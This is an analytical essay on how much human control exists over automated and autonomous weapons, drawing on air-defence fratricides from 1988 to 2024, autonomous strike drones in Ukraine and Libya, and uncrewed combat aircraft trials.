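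The director could have prevented the shot by leaving the launchers on standby, and someone could have aborted the interceptor after launch. An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the director because it believed there was enough evidence to end the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18, and points out that the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

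Hawley does not say which evidence the board had in mind, so it is hard to judge whether a well-trained director would have called off the shot. But his point about training does not depend on that, because an abort command is useful only to someone who doubts the target. The Army had taught its crews to trust the system without question, and had drilled them more in set procedures than in working out when the software might be wrong. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He has seen officials accept little more than "a warm body" at the console as meeting the requirement for human control.

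Hawley has a stake in this account, because he had predicted trouble and his report is partly about how the Army ignored him. But a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened, and the Army later accepted that the system is not always right. It added more checks before firing and taught operators to question the system's classifications. According to Hawley, it did not lengthen training by much. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not practised.

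Hawley doubts that more training would solve the problem entirely. The general in charge of Patriot training had asked how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very poor at this, and that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He places today's systems on a "dangerous middle ground", where the automation is not reliable enough to leave alone but does so much that operators lose the skill and awareness they need to take over.

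The first remedy after the F/A-18 shootdown shows how dangerous it can be to return to requiring human approval before firing. The Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to engage, even in self-defence, and required its own permission for every shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to wait for permission. In Hawley's judgement, the decision took Patriot out of the fight, and it did no harm only because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

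### The USS Gettysburg in 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and rescuers recovered them. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, the cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it.

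The carrier group had just attacked the Houthis, a Yemeni movement, who responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. The crew mistook the first jet for one of those cruise missiles. They had good reasons to doubt their information about nearby aircraft, but did not know all of them. The data link that shares aircraft positions had been down for about three hours that evening and had worked badly for weeks. The equipment that queries transponders was not working either, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know this. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the shots. The radar aircraft overhead also had a fault.

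Neither account gives the mode Aegis was in, but both describe the captain deciding to fire, which suggests that a human was in the loop, as on the Vincennes. The Navy's investigators found that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him. They also wrote that he had a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it.

People elsewhere had better information. The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on the display where the supposed cruise missile had been. At about the same time, someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The investigators found that the battle watch captain, who could have ordered the ship to break off or cease fire, gave no such order for almost five minutes. Some calls to cease fire went out, but TWZ reports that the crew ignored or did not hear them.

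Only part of those five minutes could have been used to save the jets, because both missiles left the ship within about a minute. By the time the first warnings arrived, it was probably too late to help the first crew, but a quick order might have prevented the second shot. During the delay, nothing formally prevented a shot at a third aircraft, and the published accounts do not explain why the cruiser held fire on it. Someone may have recognised it, or the engagement may have stopped in time.

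In a summary published with the investigation, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists as causes too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" from others aboard the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. These were real problems, and the Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. But the summary omits the failed identification equipment and the weak data link described in the investigation itself. A Navy officer told reporters, including TWZ's, that the identification fault affected other ships too, and another said that the service had since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis. The crew could have handled the faults better, but they didn't know that their equipment was giving them poor information.

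### Where the better information was

The four cases do not support a general rule that either the person or the machine should have the last word.

| Aircraft | How the shot came about | What could have stopped it | Why it didn't | Who or what had better information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | The captain turned a key | Not turning the key | He believed reports of a descending F-14 | The ship's computer, on altitude and code |
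| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot engaged, apparently in automatic mode | A halt, or an abort in flight | The crew accepted the classification | Not the software, which took it for a missile |
| F/A-18, 2003 | An officer readied launchers in automatic mode | Leaving them on standby, or an abort | He did not realise his order would fire them | Not the software, which had a false track |
| F/A-18, 2024 | The captain decided to fire; the Aegis mode is unpublished | Holding fire, or an order to break off | The order did not come, and the crew missed or ignored calls | The jets' crews and others in the strike group |

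The Vincennes crew might have saved the airliner by deferring more to the computer, whereas a Patriot crew might have saved the Tornado if it had been trained to defer less. Advice to trust the machine more, or less, therefore helps only if crews know which of its outputs are reliable. On the Vincennes, the altitude reading was reliable but the separate identification panel was not. A Patriot crew needed to know that radar interference could create a track for a missile that did not exist.

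The cases also show that a second person adds little protection when that person relies on the first one's information. The Vincennes's captain had an admiral's permission to engage, but the admiral had no live data link and relied on the ship's reports. The captain relied on his adviser, who relied on a petty officer. Three levels of command had therefore endorsed the same mistaken identification. On the Gettysburg, the objection that might have helped came from people outside the cruiser who were looking at a different display or sitting in the aircraft under attack.

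In 1988 and, if the published accounts of the Gettysburg are complete, in 2024, a person had to act before the ship fired. Moving a person from "on" to "in" the loop would therefore not by itself have prevented either naval accident, and neither is evidence that supervision fails more often than approval. The Patriot cases bear more directly on supervision, although the F/A-18 shot depended on an order that a person gave by mistake.

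### Successes, and the case for automatic fire

Crews kept these systems because they also work. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the 2003 war, two against friendly aircraft and nine against what were presumably real missiles. Two mistakes in 11 is a high share, 18 per cent, but that share depends on how many missiles the enemy fires as well as how often Patriot is wrong. If Iraq had fired 100 missiles and Patriot had still shot down two friendly aircraft, the share would have been about 2 per cent.

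The Houthis had tried to attack US Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times by the night of the Gettysburg accident, according to Air Force Times. More than 30 American warships have taken part in these battles. The published accounts do not record how often those ships fired automatically or how often a crew stopped a mistaken engagement, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

The strongest argument for automatic fire is that an enemy could launch a saturation attack, with more missiles than the crew can deal with one by one. Hawley accepts this argument, although he criticises Patriot. People who have to approve each shot could be overwhelmed, and so could supervisors who intervene too often because they distrust the system. The earlier calculation of the intervention window leads to the same conclusion, and US policy makes a special exception for defending ships and bases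 against such attacks.

The argument justifies using an automatic mode when many missiles are on their way, but not leaving it on at other times. As far as Hawley describes them, the 2003 Patriot accidents each involved a mistaken response to a single track in airspace that friendly aircraft were using. A crew could have spent longer on one doubtful track than on each of 20, if the Army had trained it to.

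Hawley thinks people supervise complex automation badly, yet he supports highly automatic operation in the conditions where a supervisor can do least. His answer is what he calls prudent use. Crews should assume that the system can fail, study difficult cases to learn where it tends to fail, and have equipment that designers tested with skilled operators while it could still be changed. Most of that protection comes from decisions made before the attack. Once 20 missiles are in the air, the supervisor's main contribution has probably been to decide when to switch on the automatic mode.

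Crews have to weigh the risk of firing by mistake against the risk of failing to fire, which can also be fatal. A year before the Vincennes accident, an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark in error. In response, American commanders made clear that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The Vincennes investigators listed the attack on the Stark among the reasons the captain decided to fire.

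### What accident investigators can and cannot learn

Long investigations don't follow when a sailor recognises a friendly aircraft and the crew holds fire. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry into the Vincennes is unusual in giving some idea of how often crews held fire. In the month before the accident, US ships in the region challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. From mid-June, seven of the challenges went to F-14s, and on 2 July another ship warned off a potentially threatening F-14. The report records none of these encounters as a shoot-down.

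That is evidence of restraint, including towards the type of fighter the Vincennes thought it was facing. But these crews had to act in order to fire, so the evidence doesn't show how often they would have pressed a stop button in time if their ships had fired by default.

Even the accidents are only partly documented. The Vincennes tapes recorded the aircraft's altitude second by second, but investigators could not recover what the captain and his adviser had done at their display consoles. They had to rely on memory, which was unreliable. Several sailors recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet around the time of the missile launch. According to the tapes, the aircraft reached that height 33 seconds after the missile struck, while falling towards the sea.

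Much of the remaining evidence is secret. In the released Vincennes report, the section on the ship's combat doctrine, the rules for what Aegis would do by itself, is blank. The Navy withheld many of the Gettysburg investigation's conclusions, including who faced discipline. An armed service that investigates its own accident also has to decide how much to blame its people and how much to blame the equipment it bought. Logs from uneventful watches would be more useful than accident reports for judging supervision, if they recorded every target the software proposed, every one the crew rejected and how many seconds each decision took.

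## Attack drones in combat, with and without a working override

Expendable attack drones leave a poorer record than warships do. Most destroy themselves when they attack, and often only the army that launched a drone or the company that built it knows what its software was doing. Judging how much control a person had requires knowing who chose the target, whether the drone still had a link to a person during the attack, and whether that person could have called it off. Each has to be established separately, because a pilot who chose the target carefully may be unable to stop the drone, and a drone with a perfect link to its operator may have found the target by itself.

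### From Harpy to Kargu-2

The Israeli Harpy is the oldest of these weapons. Since the early 1990s it has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters, which according to Just Security arguably makes it an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Its users decide to attack radars, and the drone finds a particular one by its transmissions. Newer drones use cameras to search for vehicles and people, and a military van can look just like a civilian one.

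The operator of a Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, keeps control for longer. In earlier versions, the operator chose the target, flew the munition most of the way and gave up control only for the final dive. The operator could change their mind until the dive unless the data connection failed, in which case the munition could continue to pursue the selected target using its terminal guidance.

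Anduril's Altius drone can recognise and track targets and hunt in a group. It is marketed with an operator on the loop, but Anduril's chief executive says an operator approves each attack. That is the company's account of how customers use its product, and it doesn't establish what happened in any particular attack.

The Kargu-2 is a small strike drone made by the Turkish company STM. A 2021 United Nations report covered its use by the Libyan government's side in the country's second civil war. According to Just Security's summary, the drones identified supply convoys and retreating forces and engaged them "without data connectivity between the operator and the munition". Some analysts have suggested that the Kargu-2 was fully autonomous, but STM disputes this and says that a human operator performs the whole of a precision strike.

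If the drones had no connection, nobody could have aborted their attacks. But the phrase about connectivity does not show that the software chose the targets, because a drone can also lose its connection after a person has marked a target, as the Switchblade can. STM's denial does not rule out that the software chose them, since it describes how the company means people to use the drone, and someone in Libya may have used it differently.

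### Drones that finish the attack without a pilot

Both armies in Ukraine now routinely use terminal guidance. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, an operator usually finds and marks a target, and software steers the drone for the final seconds. If jamming cuts the radio link, the drone stays locked on and continues its attack. In Salon, Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, describes a November 2025 attack in which a Ukrainian drone lost its link and then struck what was probably a Russian tank. A person had chosen the tank, but after the link failed nobody could have called the drone off, even if the vehicle had turned out to be Ukrainian.

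Dozens of Ukrainian units use the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small drone whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (late October 2026). At an assumed 25 metres per second, the drone covers that distance in 20 seconds. That would be enough time for a pilot who is already looking at the target to reconsider, if the link holds and the software gives control back. If jamming has cut the link, the pilot cannot intervene.

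Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. This doesn't show that the guidance had become more reliable, because the number of attempts may also have risen. In tests that month, the ministry required each drone to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. As Hindustan Times describes them, the tests didn't measure whether a pilot could still stop the drone from hitting the vehicle. The ministry says a human decides whether to use the technology.

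Ukraine used a similar combination in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators selected the final "target groups" on their screens, while the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the signal and could use their own cameras to identify and prioritise targets. If an operator marked a row of parked aircraft and the software picked one of them, the Pentagon would probably still class the drone as semi-autonomous, because a person had chosen the group. The operator could have changed that choice only while the signal lasted.

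On the Russian side, the most common example is the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. Bondar (2026) describes its basic homing system in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, based on open sources and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. The operator locks on to a target, and the software then follows a moving object that stands out from its background, with or without a link to the operator. The software does not recognise what the object is, so it would not detect the difference if the lock slipped from a military truck to a civilian one. The operator therefore makes the last judgement about whether the target is military when locking on.

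Manufacturers' claims about such guidance need checking. ZALA Aero, which makes the more expensive Russian Lancet, has credited the guidance with a Lancet's hit on a fast Ukrainian naval drone. Ukrainian specialists told Bondar's team that the flight path in the video looked more like a person steering than software. Yet a Lancet operator has said in an interview that he can switch on a feature called "Ira", which takes over in the final approach. If both accounts are right, a pilot steers the Lancet all the way to the target in only some attacks, and viewers can't be sure from the video whether this was one of them.

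Wreckage can be just as ambiguous. Militarnyi's *Russia Deploys Unknown Drone Model With Mobile Network Control* describes a version of the Iranian-designed Shahed drone with an onboard Nvidia computer that compares camera images with stored models, either to guide the final approach or to select a target automatically. In the similar Russian drones that McAuliffe describes, a person selects the target first. Since the same computer can handle both guidance and target selection, finding it in the wreckage doesn't show whether a person or the computer selected the target.

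### The V2U loses its modem

The Russian V2U is a loitering munition with a warhead of about 3 kilograms. Its first known use in combat was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. Most public information about it comes from Ukrainians who examined captured drones, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) summarises their early findings. According to Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the drone can search for and select targets by itself. It can probably also navigate by comparing its camera images with stored images of the ground. *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*, a Ukrainian news report on the same findings, adds that the drone had only one satellite navigation module. The directorate took this as a sign that its makers had given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming.

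An operator could watch video from this early version and take over flying it, because the drone carried an LTE (4G mobile network) modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider. Cranny-Evans (2025), in *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, found it harder to assess how useful the autonomous targeting was, because it wasn't clear what the developers had trained the drone to attack.

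In the best-known V2U attack, in May 2025, seven of the drones struck the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who inspects recovered drones, said they had apparently detected vehicles outside a parcel depot and people at a nearby market. Before diving, they formed a circle, using the colours painted on their wings to recognise one another. Long War Journal wrote that if the targets were civilian and the software really chose them, it may have been unable to distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones, or its programmers may have set it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides drive them.

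Ten months later, Bondar listed the attack among "documented combat incidents" and wrote that the drones had left a preplanned mission when they detected the crowd. This is a firmer claim than Beskrestnov's, which he had qualified with "apparently". People on the ground could see the drones circle and dive, but not the mission plan or whether a Russian operator was watching over the phone network. V2Us recovered in June and July still contained modems, so the drones in the May attack probably did too, and a person may have chosen the market. Bondar is more cautious about the wing markings and calls it an inference that the drones coordinate by sight.

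V2U drones that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of external communication. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. The evidence that these drones had no working override is good, because nobody can abort an attack by a drone without a receiver, whether a person or software chose the target. Ukrainian jammers also have no control signal to block.

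### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone flew into the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others, towards a petrol station 14 km from the front. It hit the wall of a nearby apartment building and exploded among people sheltering there. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) cites early reports of two dead and nine injured, and the death toll later rose to three.

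In a New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station. Once it was close, its software selected its target, most likely the propane tanks that its developers had trained it to recognise. The drone had no pilot, according to the Ukrainian officers and experts who examined the debris.

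Only part of this has been independently confirmed. The Times's reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the small Nvidia computer in each, and Nvidia confirmed what it was. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The rest comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who say that the drones had cameras but no antennas, that none of the group was transmitting, and that the computer was unencrypted, which let them read its stored terrain images and the code for its target types.

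The code matters most for determining whether a person or the software chose the target. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, explains that a missing antenna would not by itself prove that the software had chosen a target, because a drone flying a preprogrammed route to fixed coordinates doesn't need one either. Regardless of the code, the missing antenna means that nobody could have stopped the drone.

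Even if every detail is right, people disagree about what the software decided. Hindustan Times writes that the operators sent the drone to an area "without designating a target". McAuliffe calls the attack a "less comprehensive" form of autonomous targeting than the V2U's, because people chose the petrol station and the software chose only the final aim point. Her description seems more precise, because "target" could mean either the petrol station, which people selected, or a propane tank, which the software selected. A drone that may attack any tank at one named petrol station has much less freedom than one that may attack any vehicle in a district, though neither has a supervisor.

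The deaths are poor evidence that software chooses targets badly, because the drone apparently flew into a building on its way to the place its operators had picked. A pilot watching the video might have steered around it, or turned away on seeing people. But local air defence officials say Russia was deliberately sending these drones at petrol stations, and an override protects civilians only if the person controlling it wants to spare them.

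Bondar told the Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. In April she had written that Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries, or if nobody had documented the deaths well enough, but the apparent conflict is a reason not to rely heavily on any claim that a case was the first.

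### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine has also launched drones that nobody could recall, if those involved are telling the truth. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist about a 2024 test near Chasiv Yar. Ten quadcopters flew to the front to find and attack whatever was there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). "There is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said. After piloted drones flew over the area, observers concluded that the ten had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit a truck.

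According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. McAuliffe mentions reports that the drones were preprogrammed, in which case they may not have chosen their targets at all. Because the drones sent back no video, the casualty count depends on someone inspecting the area afterwards and judging what caused the damage. A man who makes drones is the source for the claim that nobody could intervene, which is the only claim that doesn't depend on footage.

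Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until the summer of 2026, is a better-placed witness. He said in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) that Ukraine had used strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea to test a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio connection to a pilot, but had not mass-produced it. However, he campaigns for such weapons and said he might go to work for a company that makes one.

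Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which hunts Russian drones in the air, fits the phrase "human on the loop" much better. The Cipher Brief describes it as designed to attack without a person approving each interception, within rules people set beforehand and under their supervision. Its targets carry nobody, so a mistake matters most when a friendly drone or a crewed aircraft is nearby. The description doesn't cover how often a supervisor has stopped an Octopus in combat.

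| Drone or attack | Who chose the target | Link during the attack | Could a person abort? | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Software, among radars | Not reported | Not reported | Known design |
| Switchblade 600, earlier versions | Operator | Until the dive, unless it failed | Until the dive, while linked | Known design |
| Altius | Operator approves the drone's proposal | Yes | Yes, before approval | Company's chief executive |
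| Kargu-2, Libya | Disputed | Reportedly none | Not without a link | UN report; manufacturer disputes autonomy |
| Ten quadcopters, 2024 | Reportedly software | None | No | Drone maker |
| V2U, May 2025 | Unclear | Probably available | Probably | Ukrainian expert |
| Spiderweb, June 2025 | Operators, at least the group | Yes, but not essential | While linked | Published accounts |
| Ukrainian drone, November 2025 | Operator | Failed before impact | Not after it failed | Published account |
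| V2U, late 2025 | Reportedly software | None | No | Ukrainian examination of wreckage |
| Molniya, July 2026 | People chose the station, reportedly software the aim point | None | No | Ukrainian officials; press saw similar drones |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea | Software | None | No | Former defence minister |
| Octopus | Software | Design assumes supervision | By design | Published description |

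### Jamming and the override

A piloted drone is useless once jamming has cut its link, so an army that expects jamming will want software that can finish the attack or fly the whole mission. But jamming also prevents supervision, because the link that carries video to the pilot also carries the command to stop. When Russian engineers removed the modem from the V2U drone, they eliminated the signal that Ukraine could jam, but also their own side's ability to override the drone.

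With terminal guidance, whether a pilot can call off an attack depends partly on the defender. A pilot who has locked a drone on to a truck may be able to break off if the defender isn't jamming. If the defender switches on a jammer, the drone attacks anyway, and the pilot, the only person who might have noticed children next to the truck, can't stop it. Defenders still have a reason to jam, because jamming stops drones that need a pilot all the way to impact.

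Armies have other ways to deal with jamming. A pilot can control a drone through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect, although Bondar notes that the cable adds weight and reduces payload and endurance. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), Russian forces have used mesh networks, in which many radios relay signals, to stay connected to distant drones. They have also sought a replacement for the Starlink satellite service since SpaceX cut off Russian users in Ukraine in February 2026. Software can also help a drone cope with jamming without choosing targets. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes drones that recognise landmarks such as crossroads, then either return home or fly on until they can pick up satellite navigation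 again.

Drone pilots are targets themselves, so an army has a reason to want drones without pilots even if no one is jamming its links. The Cipher Brief mentions a Ukrainian brigade that reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week.

On one view, a drone that loses its override and finishes its attack alone is still under human control, provided that a person chose the target. The software carries out a decision the pilot has already made, much as a shell does, and a shell can't be recalled either. Without terminal guidance, a jammed drone might come down anywhere. Kramer reports that some experts go further and expect weapons with AI to be safer than shells and unguided bombs, which fall without any check on what they will hit.

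On the other reading, the person is in control in name only, which The Cipher Brief warns will happen when targets come too fast for real review. A pilot who glimpses a blurred vehicle, marks it and turns to the next drone has approved the attack but done little to check it. If the vehicle stops beside a clinic ten seconds later, nobody can withdraw the approval.

Which reading fits depends largely on how much can change between a person's choice and the impact, and on whether the drone attacks what the person chose. Little is likely to change during twenty seconds of terminal guidance towards a tank in an open field. The drones at Zaporizhzhia had to cover at least 14 km, which takes more than nine minutes at 25 metres per second. In that time a petrol station can fill with people without the operators who chose it knowing. A late-2025 V2U searching for vehicles is even further from a human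 decision, because its operators may never have seen the vehicle it hits. The comparison with a shell is also weaker here, because a shell goes where someone aimed it.

It is reasonable to say that a human controls the routine drones of this war, but only while choosing the target and, if the link survives, for part of the time afterwards. Saying the same of a drone without a receiver would mean treating the launch as the only decision that counts. Such drones are also hard to reconcile with Russia's own diplomatic position. According to McAuliffe, Russian officials describe human control partly as the ability to alter or deactivate a system, and nobody can do either to a V2U in flight if it has no modem.

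### What reports from the front cannot show

McAuliffe writes that there are no reliable estimates of how many of these drones are in use, and that reports suggest drones with autonomous functions are a small percentage of the millions both sides have deployed. Beskrestnov is the source of several of the best-known figures and incidents, so articles that repeat them are not independent of one another. In May 2025 he estimated that Russia was using 30 to 50 V2Us a day. By October 2026 he was an adviser to Ukraine's president, and in UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets* he said dozens of Molniyas with autonomous control appear every day in the Zaporizhzhia sector alone.

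That second figure would be large. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones in September 2025, or 73 a day along the whole front, and may be launching many more now. But Beskrestnov describes drones that navigate by landmarks and carry out tasks "without constant communication with an operator". We can't tell from this how many choose what to hit, because it could also include drones that only find their own way or finish an attack on a target someone has marked.

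Investigators can't calculate error rates either, because to count an error they have to know what the drone was meant to attack. At Zaporizhzhia the unencrypted computers offered a clue, but Russia could easily encrypt the next batch. Investigators also learn most from drones that fail to explode or were brought down, and these may not be typical. If a software fault makes a drone more likely to crash intact, the fault will look more common in the wreckage than it is. Published videos probably make faults look rarer than they are, because an army has little reason to release footage of its failures.

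Aborted attacks leave the least evidence. When a pilot sees a family beside a target truck and steers the drone into an empty field, there is no strike to investigate, and the published accounts include no count of such cases. The accounts therefore cannot show whether pilots with a working link often use it to spare people or mostly use it to improve their aim. The launching army's video and control logs could show which is true for piloted drones, but Small Wars Journal notes that there may be no such records for drones without a link.

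## Armed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles under supervision

Unlike expendable drones, reusable vehicles travel by themselves for long periods, carry weapons that separate from them, and have to come back, sometimes still armed. An uncrewed fighter that survives its mission can also bring back recordings that let its owner check who chose a target and when. Many vehicles that their makers call autonomous navigate with a person on the loop but fire only with a person in the loop.

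### American drones that fly with fighters

The US Air Force is buying jet-powered drones called Collaborative Combat Aircraft to fly alongside its crewed fighters. The two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that both companies won production contracts in June 2026. The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 in all, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.

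Several test flights have shown how a fighter pilot might direct such a drone. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) describes an October 2025 flight in which an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, another General Atomics drone, over a Nevada test range. In a later flight, covered in The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026), the pilot had the MQ-20 manoeuvre, change its waypoints, fly patrol patterns and carry out simulated attacks. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A for the first time. The pilot gave broad tactical instructions, and the drone's software determined how to fly them.

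In these flights, the pilot was on the loop for the drone's movement. The drone didn't wait for approval of each turn, but the pilot could order it to change course. Because an F-22 has only one seat, the pilot has to fly the fighter while supervising the drone, and must divide attention between the drone's alerts and everything else in the cockpit. The tablet seems to be more than a temporary solution, since The War Zone quotes a budget request for kits, including tablets and cables, that would let F-22s control these drones.

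In *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), Hepworth, Assaad and two colleagues argue that the usual idea of human control fits this relationship badly because it assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who manages it in detail. They prefer "command", borrowing from the military practice of mission command, in which leaders set the purpose, the acceptable risk and the intended result, and let subordinates decide how to achieve it. An F-22 pilot who tells a drone to patrol an area, without steering it there, is doing something similar.

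The comparison has limits, some of which Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge. They ask whether a machine can meet the principles of mission command, such as trust, shared understanding and initiative, and answer "Yes and No" for several of them. A drone can be programmed to ask for clarification of a confusing order, as a human wingman might, but it can't be held to account for carrying the order out badly. Mission command also includes monitoring progress, so it still requires a working link and an override. In the American programme, the pilot's role in directing movement is close to command, but the Air Force has promised much tighter control over weapons.

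### Who decides to fire

A YFQ-44A drone fired its first missile, a radar-guided air-to-air AIM-120, at a virtual target over the Mojave Desert in July 2026. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026), these drones "will not autonomously employ weapons", and only a human operator can decide to release one. In the same press release, General Dale White, who oversees major weapons programmes, says the drones can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

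The two statements are compatible if the operator chooses the target and the software handles the rest. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* describes the July test this way. The onboard software searched for the target, locked on and calculated an intercept course. A supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire, and the computer then released the missile. New Atlas adds that US combat protocol forbids autonomous weapon release, but this is too broad, because the promise covers only this programme and the American Phalanx system has fired by itself for decades.

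How much the Air Force's promise means depends on what a pilot may put into the "parameters". A pilot might look at one hostile aircraft 70 km from the drone and approve an attack as soon as it comes within 40 km. If the two are closing at 500 metres per second (an invented figure, like the distances), the drone fires a minute later. The pilot is in the loop because the pilot selected the target, and also has a minute to withdraw approval. If the pilot instead tells the drone to attack any fighter that enters a certain area, the pilot has still defined the parameters, but the drone selects the target and the pilot is now on the loop. The Air Force's promise appears to rule out the second order, while White's phrase would fit either.

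A US Navy trial in December 2025 came closer to the second kind of order, although the enemy was simulated. Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes two real target drones, flown by Shield AI software and directed by a simulated F/A-18. The F/A-18 assigned the drones patrol locations to defend. When two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter, the drones responded "according to their mission tasking". It is unclear from the article whether anyone had to approve a simulated shot, so the trial can't be classed as human-in-the-loop or human-on-the-loop for weapons.

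The Air Force also says the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times", which cannot be literally true if an enemy jams the link. In the example of the approved fighter, the link might fail after the pilot gives approval but before the drone fires. The Pentagon's 2012 rule on lost links would have allowed the drone to fire, since the pilot had already selected the target. Holding fire would be safer if the pilot had just noticed a mistake. The press release doesn't specify whether the drone would fire or hold fire.

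### One mission, from take-off to missile

Australia's MQ-28A Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed with the Royal Australian Air Force, has fired at a real aircraft while people in another aircraft supervised it. On 8 December 2025 it destroyed a jet-powered target drone over the Woomera range in South Australia, according to The War Zone's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. Boeing's statement (2025) gives the order of events in enough detail to trace how authority passed from one place to the next.

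The Ghost Bat and two crewed aircraft, an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter and an E-7A Wedgetail radar aircraft, took off from separate locations. Operators aboard the E-7A direct other aircraft. An operator on the ground was probably responsible for the Ghost Bat during take-off, though Boeing doesn't say. Once it was in the air, an operator aboard the E-7A "took custodianship" of it, which gave that operator oversight of both safety and the engagement.

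The Ghost Bat joined the Super Hornet in combat formation. The Super Hornet identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the targeting data. The Ghost Bat then adjusted its own position, received authorisation from the E-7A and fired an AIM-120.

The drone therefore handled some of its own movement, the fighter supplied the target and the radar aircraft's crew gave permission. In a war, a commander above all three would have decided beforehand which aircraft they could attack and who could approve a shot. Boeing calls this an "autonomous weapon engagement", but under the US definitions it was probably semi-autonomous, since a person authorised the attack on that target. A reader who saw only Boeing's headline claims could easily conclude that the drone had decided to fire. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) describes the same shot without mentioning who authorised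 it.

Dividing the work this way can make a mistake less likely, but only if the person who approves has separate information. An E-7A has its own powerful radar, so its operator may be able to check the fighter's track. An operator who looks only at the shared track relies on the Super Hornet crew's judgement, much as the admiral who gave the Vincennes permission to fire relied on the ship's own reports.

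Control passed from the ground to the E-7A before there was a target. Transfers later in a mission are harder. For example, if the E-7A runs low on fuel, it may have to hand control of the Ghost Bat to a second radar aircraft. The Pentagon advises that the first operator keep control until the second is ready, but this doesn't settle what happens to decisions the first operator has already made.

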